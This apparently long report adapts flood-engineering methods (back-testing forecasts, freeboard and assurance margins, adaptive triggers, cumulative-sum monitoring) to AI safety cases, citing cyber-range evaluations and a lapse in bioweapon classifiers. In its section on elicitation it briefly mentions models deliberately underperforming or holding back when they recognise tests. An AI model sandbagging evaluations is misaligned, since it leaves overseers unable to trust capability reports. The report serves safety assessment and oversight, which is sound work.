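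Official American guidance still largely leaves engineers to decide whether and how to adjust flood estimates for change. Bulletin 17C, the current federal guidelines on flood frequency, assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistical pattern of floods stays the same over time, and does not explain how to account for change. In its 2025 study of the north-central states, USGS found little consensus on which adjustment method to use, or even on whether to adjust. But it considers an adjustment important when the changes, particularly increases, have a plausible cause and engineers expect them to continue during the life of the project. USGS adjusted its own estimates to 2020 conditions but did not project them further. These estimates do not replace the published ones for those states.

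### Choosing a forecast for an AI system

An AI deployment is like a river basin that people are altering. An engineer knows when a dam began holding back water, and a developer knows when it replaced the AI model, added a tool or admitted more users. The developer can also often run the same tests before and after the change. The updated stationary model is therefore a sensible default for AI, although Luke and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from rivers.

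The developer does not control attackers or other companies' models and, as with the climate, has no second world to use for comparison. It knows that they are changing, but usually has only a vague idea of what they will do next.

A river may also stabilize once a town is complete, whereas an AI developer may release another model within months. An updated estimate therefore has to cover a short period. If the imaginary company's risk doubles every six months, an estimate that assumes risk stays at the first month's level will understate the total risk by about 11% over three months and by about half over a year.

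The following rule is a proposal based on the flood evidence.

| Forecast | When to use it | Example for the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old estimate | No listed condition has changed, and new results agree with the old ones | Reviewers' error rate on the same kinds of conversation |
| Update and hold | A known change has altered the level, but its next step is hard to predict | Share of attacks that succeed after a model update |
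| Extrapolate | The cause is known and likely to continue for the whole period, and extrapolation has done best in past tests | Number of conversations next quarter |

A single safety case can use more than one of these methods. The company might extrapolate the number of attempted attacks from its daily logs, but update the share that succeeds and then hold it constant. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of failures that includes the growth the company understands best.

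If the company has reason to expect the risk to rise but cannot estimate how fast, it should still show what would happen at a plausible rate. Holding the estimate constant is a forecasting choice and provides no evidence that the risk will stay constant. Milly and colleagues' warning about missed trends matters more here than for a small bridge, because underestimating a catastrophic risk could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

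### Fast trends and sudden jumps

Many capability scores have risen steeply and consistently, which may seem to justify an exception to the default, but forecasts based on such trends can still be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

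Extrapolation was still better than assuming no progress, but it underestimated growth. A safety-case author using the November estimate would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, about half the 5.9-fold growth implied by the February rate. The newer models then beat even the February trend.

AISI checked whether its February result depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures how well the existing models agree with each other, so it cannot rule out that a new model will break the pattern. AISI also had few models to fit, and only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

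The size of the jump depends on the tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. AISI found that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time on METR's broader software tasks only from 4.2 to 4 months.

Results changed more abruptly on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

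According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

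These results don't measure the risk from the public products, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. But the results are still a serious problem for forecasting. If an author had only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, all three forecasts would have predicted more failures, including the trend line, which stays at zero when every earlier result is zero.

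More detailed tests might have given some warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on its FrontierCyber tests. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge. The improvement was large, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some challenges at every level below elite.

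A gradual improvement can look sudden when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts, and raising that rate to 99% will increase completions to about 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the effect is still a good reason to record how far each attempt got. In AISI's April tests on The Last Ones, for example, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

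### Running a back-test

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its predictions with what happened next. Luke and colleagues ran a back-test on rivers, and a developer can run one on its past models.

1. Choose a measurement that bears on the safety claim, such as the share of a fixed set of attacks that succeed. Run it on every past model still available, with the same tools and computing budget.
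2. Put the models in order of date, including important updates between releases, and choose a cut-off.
3. Using only what people knew at the cut-off, forecast the next result in all three ways. Give a range for each.
4. Record the size and direction of the error, and whether the result fell within the range.
5. Move the cut-off forward by one model and repeat.

The forecasts should extend as far ahead as the safety case does. A method that predicts the next three months well may be useless for predicting a year ahead. The developer also has to make each forecast using only information available at the date it starts from. Testing the 4.7-month doubling time on models from 2025, for instance, would prove little, because AISI used models from that period to estimate it.

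AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what newer models can do. Without the limit, newer models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. When scores on a test are already near the maximum, a forecast can also look accurate in a back-test simply because the scores had no room to rise.

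Suppose the imaginary company has tested six generations of its model, and the number of successful attacks per 1,000 was 4, 6, 9, 10, 24 and 26. It starts forecasting after the second generation. To keep the example simple, "keep" uses the average of all earlier results, "update" uses the latest result, and "extrapolate" assumes that the latest percentage change will repeat.

| Generation | Keep | Update | Extrapolate | Actual result |
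|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 9 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 10 | 11.1 | 24 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 24 | 57.6 | 26 |
| Typical error | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | |

Keeping the old estimate did worst. Updating did slightly better than extrapolating, but four forecasts are far too few to establish a difference that small. The directions of the errors are more informative. The updated forecast was too low every time, as expected while a risk is rising, so the company should not treat it as cautious. Extrapolation missed the jump in generation 5, then projected the same jump again.

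Luke and colleagues could compare the methods across 1,250 rivers, but a developer has only a few generations of its own models. Developers and testing institutes could get closer to that sample size by pooling back-tests of many measurements across many models. The results would still be correlated, since the same advance can raise many scores at once, but they would give a better idea of which method usually works and how badly it fails when it doesn't.

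### Reporting a failed back-test

The safety case should keep the original forecast, with its date and range, beside the actual result. After a bad forecast, a developer may be tempted to publish only a new curve, fitted to data that include the surprising result. That curve will match the past well, including the jump that the old one missed, and readers will not be able to tell that the method failed.

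It should also explain which claims relied on the forecast and what the developer has done about them. The imaginary company in the example might write: "In March we forecast that 10 in 1,000 test attacks would succeed against our next model, with a range of 7 to 15. The result was 24. We do not yet know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. We have withdrawn our claim about public access, limited the model to vetted customers and begun testing a revised forecast, which has no track record yet."

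AISI's account of its cyber trend has several of these features. AISI reports both earlier doubling times, acknowledges that newer models exceeded both trends, and leaves open whether progress has permanently accelerated. A developer that has to keep operating cannot wait for results from enough models to settle the question, but it can shorten the period its safety case covers or assume the faster trend until new results justify a slower one.

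## Setting the margin

Even a forecasting method with a good record will be off by some amount. A margin is the gap that an engineer or developer keeps between the estimated risk or load and the limit, so that an ordinary forecasting error doesn't lead to failure. Levee builders make the levee higher than the expected flood. An AI developer can require the estimated chance of failure to stay well below what its board would accept.

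### What a margin has to cover

Part of the margin covers estimation error, since today's risk may already be higher than the estimate. To see how much each choice in their analysis of Nepalese rivers affected the estimated flood levels, Sharma and colleagues tried three sets of prior assumptions, two versions of the model and thousands of plausible sets of parameters. The estimates varied more across the sets of parameters than between models or priors. But both versions of the model used the same family of curves, so a different family might have changed the estimates more.

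Another part of the margin covers change during the design life. If engineers expect the flood level to rise by a foot in that time, they need to make the levee a foot higher, plus some extra in case the level rises by more.

The rest of the margin covers causes that nobody put in the model, such as an uprooted tree that blocks a bridge and raises the water behind it. The open internet connection in Anthropic's cyber tests was one such cause. Engineers cannot use a model to calculate how much margin to leave for something it omits, so they rely on judgement and records of past surprises.

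### Counting each uncertainty once

It is easy to allow for the same error twice. USGS estimated the 1% flood on the Big Piney River at between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. An engineer who designs for 22.85 feet has already allowed for most of the estimation error, so adding three feet "for uncertainty in the estimate" would count it again. Adding height for waves or floating trees would be reasonable, because the range doesn't include them. Double counting wastes money, and it can make a margin look generous when it contains nothing for causes that nobody modelled.

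AI developers can also count the same uncertainty twice. A developer with 3,000 test runs and no failures may use the 95% upper bound of 0.1% as its failure rate. That bound already allows for the limited number of runs, so the developer should not multiply it by a further factor because the sample was small. Similarly, the gap between a back-test's forecast and the next result includes sampling error, better attackers and everything else that changed between the two tests. A margin based on such gaps already covers all of these to some extent.

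Multiplying worst cases together also exaggerates the margin. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most twice its estimate, and 95% confident that growth will be at most three times its forecast. Multiplying gives a factor of six, which assumes that both errors reach their limits together. If the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 95% factor is

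e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 3.7

The smaller factor is wrong if one cause could produce both errors. For example, a new attack method unknown to the testers would make today's estimate too low and also make the risk grow faster as the method spreads. In that case, the developer should use a factor closer to six.

### A fixed height above the flood

A levee's freeboard is its height above the design flood. In a policy reproduced by the National Academies, the US Federal Insurance Administration explained that freeboard allows for uncertainties that "cannot be fully or readily considered in an analytical fashion".

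It chose three feet, which is still the basic American figure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the national flood insurance programme and decides which levees to recognise on its flood maps. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a river levee must stand at least three feet above the 1% flood. It needs another foot near bridges and other narrow places, where debris can pile up, and another half foot at its upstream end. FEMA may accept as little as two feet if engineers analyse the errors in the flood estimate and the likely debris, sediment and ice. A coastal levee must stand one foot above the 1% wave or the highest wave run-up, whichever is greater.

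A fixed height is easy to check with a surveyor's level and to write into law. When the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) proposed a more flexible method in the 1990s, state and local officials objected that many states required a specific number of feet. FEMA relayed this objection in a letter included in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000).

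The method's main fault is that three feet gives different protection on different rivers. On the Big Piney, the 90% range for the 1% flood is only 2.25 feet wide. At Rabuwabazar in Nepal, Sharma and colleagues found a range 3.5 metres wide, so three feet would cover about a quarter of it.

The American rule also requires engineers to show that a levee will keep its minimum freeboard as the soil settles, but it doesn't require them to forecast a rise in the river. The City of Mandeville (2017), in Louisiana, warns in a flyer on freeboard for buildings that the programme's flood studies leave out future development and sea level rise. If the 1% flood rises by two feet, a levee built to the minimum has one foot of freeboard left, even if nobody made an error.

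### A required chance of holding back the flood

The US Army Corps of Engineers announced in *ETL 1110-2-546*, a technical letter, that it no longer used freeboard to account for uncertainty when designing levees. It instead used assurance, the probability that a levee will contain a particular flood, given the errors in the estimates.

Suppose the estimated height of the 1% flood has a standard error of 1.5 feet and the errors follow a bell curve. Three feet of freeboard is then two standard errors, and the levee has a 98% chance of containing the true 1% flood. If the standard error is three feet, the same freeboard gives only an 84% chance.

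A circular from USACE (2010) combined assurance with the older rule. A river levee needed at least 90% assurance of containing the 1% flood, even if this took more than three feet of freeboard. It could have less than three feet if its assurance was at least 95%, but never less than two feet. In the example, the first levee could be lowered to about 2.5 feet of freeboard, while the second would have to be raised to about 3.8 feet.

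This uses money better because it adds height where the estimates are worst. The circular expired in August 2012, according to a USACE bulletin (2019), so its percentages are no longer binding. FEMA still uses the three-foot rule, but it revised part of its *Guidance for Flood Risk Analysis and Mapping, Levees* (2023) to match the Corps' current practice.

Assurance depends on engineers knowing the size of their errors. If they leave out a source of error or give one too narrow a range, the calculated assurance will be too high. The percentage also applies to only one size of flood. A levee with 95% assurance against the 1% flood can still fail in a larger one, and the 95% figure doesn't measure how often that will happen. The Corps evaluated a levee in its condition at the time, so its finding allowed for errors in the present estimate much better than for changes in the river.

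### An allowance for a dated future

England's Environment Agency tells developers how much to add to river flows, rainfall and sea levels to allow for climate change. Its guidance, *Flood risk assessments: climate change allowances*, lists amounts for different places and dates. For the Anglian district, on the east coast, the 2022 version gives two main allowances for sea level rise between 2000 and 2125. The "higher central" allowance is 1.20 metres, which 70% of the projections stay below in a scenario with very high emissions. The "upper end" allowance is 1.60 metres, which 95% stay below.

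The annual allowance for sea level rise also increases over time. The higher central figure is 5.8 millimetres a year until 2035 and 13 millimetres a year after 2095. A sea wall that serves from 2030 to 2090 therefore needs a total allowance of about 0.58 metres, while one that serves from 2060 to 2120 needs about 0.72 metres, although both last 60 years.

For projects that are very sensitive to flooding and will last beyond the end of the century, the Agency adds a high-end scenario called H++. Under H++, sea level rises 1.9 metres by 2100, compared with about 1.15 metres under the upper end allowance. Engineers use H++ to test how a design would cope with an extreme but credible future, and may then leave room to raise the wall later instead of building it to full height at once.

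These allowances are the closest of the three methods to what a safety case needs, because they change with the date. But their accuracy depends on the climate projections behind them. "95%" means 95% of projections under one emissions scenario, so the chance that the real sea will stay below that level may not be 95%. H++ has no probability, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether the extra protection is worth its cost. The allowances also leave out errors in the estimate of today's flood, so an engineer who uses them still needs some freeboard.

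### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union now has an official code of practice for general-purpose AI that calls for a margin. Independent experts wrote the code, and developers can follow it voluntarily to meet the law's requirements. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as adequate for that purpose. The code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced models.

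Developers who sign the code must define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set it in advance, so they cannot easily relax it when they want to release a model.

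When developers compare a model with these criteria, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The chapter gives examples of each: capabilities may improve after the assessment, tests may fail to bring out what a model can do, and attackers may get round the safeguards. Developers should also consider how accurate similar past assessments were, which is a good reason to run back-tests and keep the results.

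This matches the engineers' list fairly closely. Estimation error and change both appear, and a record of past accuracy gives at least some idea of what earlier models left out. The code also requires a developer to act before going ahead if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. Each developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

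The code sets no minimum size or unit for the margin, and it lets developers give their risk estimates in words. A company could therefore call its margin "substantial", which an assessor could not check. But developers must give the EU's AI Office details of the margins they used, along with the foreseeable conditions that would undermine their reasons for accepting the risk. An assessor can use this requirement to ask how large each margin is, which errors it covers and what evidence supports its size.

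### Warning thresholds and weak tests

Developers usually leave a safety margin by setting a warning threshold below a dangerous capability. Google's alert thresholds work this way, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies generally commit to testing whether a model is approaching a dangerous level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used an easier task as the warning. The company would assume a model had not reached its thresholds for automating AI research until the model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

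The gap has to be at least as large as the progress a model might make before the next test. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous once it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Scores have risen by up to 12 points between rounds of testing, and better tools have added up to 8 points to the scores of models already released. A warning at 30% would cover both. If the testers also improved their tools between rounds, some of those 8 points are already counted in the 12, and the company could set the warning a little higher.

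The 8 points are an allowance for weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it better tools, more computing power or further training. Under the EU code, testers must at least match both the efforts of people likely to misuse the model and the way ordinary customers are expected to use it. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately does badly.

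The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their elicitation methods. It records practices such as setting flexible limits on how much text a model may use in cyber tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Methods like these reduce the allowance a developer needs for hidden ability, because some of that ability appears in the score.

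We propose that developers estimate the rest by retesting old models with the latest tools. If a model solved 20% of the tasks at release and solves 28% a year later with the same weights, the original test missed 8 percentage points that users might have found within the year. Retesting several old models would give a range of gaps, but that range might still understate the gap for a new model, especially one that recognises tests and holds back.

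Anthropic's 2025 policy included headroom of this kind. The company tested versions of its models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and it allowed for the possibility that someone would steal or fine-tune a model in the months after the test. It acknowledged that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

### Anthropic's buffer in effective compute

Anthropic's policy used to call for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a new model improves on relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold.

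The buffer meant that a warning should come while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. If the company tested at every fourfold increase, a model that just avoided the warning could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving only a 1.5-fold gap to cover both better elicitation and errors in the tests.

How long a buffer like this lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of ordinary progress in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, which multiplies effective compute by nine. At that pace, a model line would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last about five months.

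Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, together with a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's compute for elicitation. It explained that specific methods could become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It instead required testers to match the efforts of likely attackers and informally estimate how further progress would affect the results.

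Anthropic was right that nobody could justify a margin of six rather than four or ten. Levee engineers could not have justified a margin of exactly three feet either, and they kept that rule for decades because anyone could see whether a levee met it. An informal estimate may be more accurate, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell when a developer has let the margin shrink.

### The margin for the imaginary company

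A developer that can estimate the probability of a defined failure can calculate the part of the margin that covers growth. Suppose the imaginary company's board tightens its limit to a 2% chance of a serious safeguard failure over 12 months. The company can work back from that limit to the highest acceptable chance of failure in the first month.

| How the risk changes | Highest chance in the first month | Margin factor |
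|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.168% | 1 |
| Doubles every six months | 0.082% | 2.0 |
| Doubles every three months | 0.035% | 4.8 |

The margin factor is how many times lower the first month's risk must be than it would need to be without growth. When the risks are small, the factor is close to the average of the monthly multipliers:

margin factor ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

Here g_t is the risk in month t divided by the risk in the first month. The factor depends on both the growth rate and the length of the period. If the risk doubles every six months, extending the case from one year to two raises the factor from 2.0 to 5.1.

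The company estimates a risk of 0.1% for the first month. This is acceptable if the risk stays the same, but too high if the risk doubles every six months. The company would then have to cut the starting risk by nearly a fifth or end the case after ten months. If the risk doubles every three months, it would have to cut the starting risk by about two-thirds or end the case after seven months.

The company doesn't know which growth rate is right. If it averages the chance of failure over all three, weighted by the probabilities its staff gave earlier, the first month's limit is about 0.076%, a factor of 2.2. That average already includes the fastest growth, so applying the factor of 4.8 as well would count it twice. But if the fastest growth occurs, a company that started at 0.076% has a 4.3% chance of failure over the year, more than double what the board allowed. A board that could not accept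 this should use 0.035% instead.

None of these figures allows for error in the estimate of the first month's risk. Suppose the company plans for doubling every six months, and the upper end of its range for the first month is twice its best estimate. The upper end must then be no higher than 0.082%, so the best estimate must be no higher than 0.041%. The company would have to reduce its current figure of 0.1% by more than half, and would still have no margin for causes it left out.

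### Whether a benchmark score can measure safety

Flood engineers measure their margins in feet, and a foot of levee keeps out a foot of water. AI margins have no such physical unit. A model that scores ten points below a dangerous level might be far from causing harm, or one small improvement away. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, a gain of only nine points on each step changed the attack from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding.

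A flood margin in feet does not measure risk directly either. Three feet might give 98% assurance on one river and 84% on another, and engineers know this only because they have a curve that relates water levels to probabilities. An AI developer needs a similar way to convert test scores into risk. It can test whether a score predicts how often attacks succeed and, if it does, express the margin as a probability of failure. It can also express the margin as the number of months before an ordinary rate of progress would use it up, or the number of hours skilled attackers would need to break a safeguard.

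This reply is sound in principle, but AI developers have much weaker conversions than engineers do. Engineers base a flood curve on decades of measurements from the same river, and the way water gets over a levee cannot suddenly change. An AI developer may have results from six models, and the next model may do something that none of them could, as happened on AISI's hardest cyber range.

The errors can also be larger than the margins. When Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of any harmful answer in a deployment, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A company with errors of that size could not rely on a margin of a factor of two, or even 4.8, however carefully it had calculated the growth. Converting the margin into months doesn't avoid the problem, because the conversion depends on a forecast of progress.

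A safety case should therefore state the margin in the units the developer measured, how that margin converts into risk, and the evidence for the conversion. Without that evidence, a ten-point gap can still help the developer decide how soon to test again or how widely to release the model, but the developer cannot use it to show that the risk is below the board's limit.

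## Monitoring the assumptions and setting triggers early enough

A margin that covers years of unknown growth can cost more than a developer will pay, and the developer may have no good evidence for how large it should be. Engineers with this problem sometimes build for the conditions they expect in the near future, keep measuring, and strengthen the structure when the measurements show they need to. This costs less at the start, but it fails if the warning comes too late to act on.

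### The observational method

Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer, set out this approach, which he called the observational method, in a 1969 lecture. Builders seldom know exactly how the ground will behave until they dig. Designing for the worst ground they can imagine is expensive, but designing for typical ground is dangerous if the actual ground is worse. Peck's method, slightly condensed, has five steps.

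1. Investigate the site, and estimate both the most probable conditions and the worst that fit the evidence.
2. Design for the most probable conditions.
3. Choose what to measure during construction, and calculate the readings to expect under the probable conditions and under the worst.
4. Choose a response in advance to every serious deviation that anyone can foresee.
5. Take the measurements, and change the design to suit the ground.

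One of Peck's examples was a deep excavation in Chicago, where steel struts held the walls apart. The contractor used lighter struts than the usual worst-case rule required, measured the load in every one and kept spares on site. The contractor needed only a few of the spares.

Peck thought skipping the fourth step was among the worst mistakes an engineer could make with the method. He also ruled out the method wherever builders cannot alter the design once work has begun. Eurocode 7, the European standard for foundations, also requires that readings arrive early and often enough for the response to succeed.

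The method therefore suits a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but not a model with published weights, because the developer of such a model has to build in the whole safety margin before release.

Engineers also have to leave the trigger unchanged after setting it. In 2004 an excavation for an underground railway collapsed beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway and killed four people. The walls had moved further than the design allowed, and the engineers had responded by recalculating and raising the permitted movement. The official inquiry criticised this, along with errors in the design of the bracing. An AI developer can make the same mistake if a model reaches a warning score and the developer then decides that the test was too easy.

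### London's flood plan

Flood planners apply the same idea to plans that span decades. In an adaptive pathway, they set out several possible sequences of measures, build only the first measures, and specify in advance the conditions under which they will choose among the rest.

The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012. London relies on the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, and on several hundred kilometres of walls and embankments to protect it from tidal floods. Because nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, the Agency planned to maintain the existing defences first, raise them later, and only then choose among options that included improving the Barrier and building another one downstream.

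The Agency tracks ten indicators, including average sea level, the height of storm surges, peak river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of times the Barrier closes and the amount of building on the flood plain. It reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. If an indicator changes faster than expected, the Agency brings forward the decisions that depend on it.

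After the first ten-year review, the Agency's 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let the Agency leave the Barrier open on more tides, which limits wear on the gates. The update also calls for choosing long-term defences by 2040 so that they can be working by 2070. The thirty years between those dates are the lead time, the time needed to detect a change, decide on a response and put it in place.

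One indicator had been high long before, in the winter of 2013–14, when the Agency closed the Barrier 50 times, about as many closures as it thinks the machinery can sustain year after year. But most of those closures were in response to heavy river flow during an exceptionally wet winter, and the Agency did not treat one season as a trend. Anyone who sets a trigger has to act early enough without acting on noise.

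### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger is a value of a monitored indicator, set in advance, at which a stated action must begin. The trigger is easy to calculate when the indicator rises steadily. For example, if new sea defences take 30 years to complete and the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, planners must decide by the time the sea is 24 centimetres below the limit.

AI risks may grow by multiplication instead. If a risk doubles every D months and the lead time is L months, then

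trigger = limit × 2^(−L/D)

Suppose a company takes three months to detect a change and another three to respond, so L is six months. The trigger has to be half the limit if the risk doubles every six months, and a quarter of the limit if it doubles every three.

These fractions refer to the risk at the time the data describe. If the risk doubles every six months and the data arrive three months late, the true risk is already at 71% of the limit when staff see a figure of half the limit. The response takes up the remaining three months before the risk reaches the limit.

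| Doubling time of the risk | Lead time 1.5 months | Lead time 6 months | Lead time 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% of the limit | 71% | 50% |
| 6 months | 84% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 months | 71% | 25% | 6% |

The imaginary company with the free chatbot set a limit of 0.5% on the chance of a serious safeguard failure in any one month. Its risk starts at 0.1%. If the risk doubles every six months, it reaches the trigger of 0.25% after about eight months and the limit six months later. If the risk instead doubles every three months, it passes the same trigger after four months and reaches 1%, twice the limit, by the time the response is in place six months later. The right trigger would have been 0.125%. The risk reaches that level within the first month, so the company should strengthen the safeguard before launch.

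The table also shows why it is worth spending money to respond faster. A company that cuts its lead time from six months to six weeks can wait until the risk reaches 71% of the limit before responding, even when the risk doubles every three months. It could shorten its lead time by writing and rehearsing the response in advance, training reserve reviewers, and giving one named person the authority to restrict access without a meeting.

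A three-month delay in detection is plausible. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic took about that long to notice one of the incidents in its cyber tests.

The formula assumes that risk rises gradually past the trigger. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, one OpenAI model failed every attempt and its successors succeeded in every completed run, so a trigger set anywhere between zero and 100% would have given no warning. Monitoring can therefore replace only the part of a margin that covers gradual change, and the part that covers jumps is still needed.

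### Indicators that test a claim

Serious failures are too rare for the company to measure its monthly chance of failure directly, so it has to monitor something that happens more often and rises and falls with the risk.

Developers of self-driving cars have a method for choosing such measurements. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the work on the standard, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

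Suppose a safety case relies on the claim that a car's sensors lose sight of a pedestrian for more than a second at most once in a million encounters. The developer can count these lapses across the whole fleet. Most are harmless because the pedestrian is on the pavement, but a rate of five in a million would still mean that a claim the safety case relies on is false. Discovering this by counting collisions might take years.

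The next table does this for the imaginary company. The figures are illustrative, and the choice of indicators is a proposal.

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can review every flagged conversation | Flags per reviewer per day | 70% of what one reviewer can handle | Stop admitting new users and call in trained reserves |
| The model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack | Score on fixed hacking tests with the best tools now available | 30%, where experts put the danger at 50% | Limit cyber questions to vetted customers and retest |
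| Attacks rarely get past the safeguard | Successes in a weekly run of test attacks | An alarm from a sequential test | Repeat the run within two days, then tighten the safeguard |
| The classifier screens every conversation | Answers without a matching classifier decision | One | Block that route to the model |

The formula gives the first trigger. If flags double every six months and the company needs three months to notice the rise and bring in reviewers, it has to start when flags reach 71% of review capacity.

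Some indicators look useful but can mislead. Anthropic has reported that the amount of code each of its engineers contributes had risen to eight times its earlier level by the second quarter of 2026. This figure is quick to collect and rises before any new model appears. But in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts the quantity of code and ignores the quality. An indicator like this can prompt a closer look, but a company should not tie a major action to it without knowing how it relates to the risk.

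### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the company runs 10,000 test attacks every week and about 100 succeed. Chance alone makes the weekly number vary, with a standard deviation of about 10. A result of 112 could be bad luck or the start of a trend.

The company could sound an alarm whenever a single week's figure exceeds 130, three standard deviations above normal. That would give a false alarm about once every 741 weeks. But if the true average rose to 110, the company would wait 44 weeks on average for an alarm.

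The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum. It adds up small excesses that are unremarkable one at a time. To catch a rise from 100 to 110, the company takes the midpoint, 105, and each week updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 105)

Here x_t is the number of successful attacks in week t. A normal week lowers the total, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen level, such as 50.

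Suppose nine weekly results are 98, 104, 112, 109, 117, 108, 121, 103 and 118. The running total is then 0, 0, 7, 11, 23, 26, 42, 40 and 53. The alarm sounds in the ninth week, although no single result comes near 130.

A lower alarm level finds a change sooner but gives more false alarms. The averages below come from standard theory for a bell curve.

| Rule | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise from 100 to 110 |
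|---|---|---|
| Running total above 30 | 118 | 6.4 |
| Running total above 40 | 335 | 8.4 |
| Running total above 50 | 931 | 10.4 |
| Single week above 130 | 741 | 44 |

A company that watches eight indicators in this way gets eight times as many false alarms. With the level at 30, it would get one about every 15 weeks, and staff might well learn to ignore them. Raising the level to 50 would reduce this to about one every two years but add four weeks' delay. The company can also use both levels, taking a low-effort step such as repeating the tests at 30 and restricting access at 50.

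Faster change is easier to detect. If the number of successful attacks doubles every six months, the total passes 50 after about eight weeks, when the success rate has risen by roughly a quarter. This would leave another month to check the result within the three months assumed above for detection.

The calculation assumes that weekly results are independent and that their average is known and stable. Test results can drift for harmless reasons, such as a new version of the testing software, and persistence from one week to the next makes random variation look like a trend, as it does with rivers. A fixed set of attacks also cannot reveal a method it doesn't include. The company therefore needs a second set that testers keep up to date, with a new baseline each time they change it.

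### Eleven months without a classifier

A test for change cannot detect a fault that was present from the first day. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such fault, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, separate models that cut off a conversation when it turns to making biological weapons. It first deployed models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where its contractors worked with the models.

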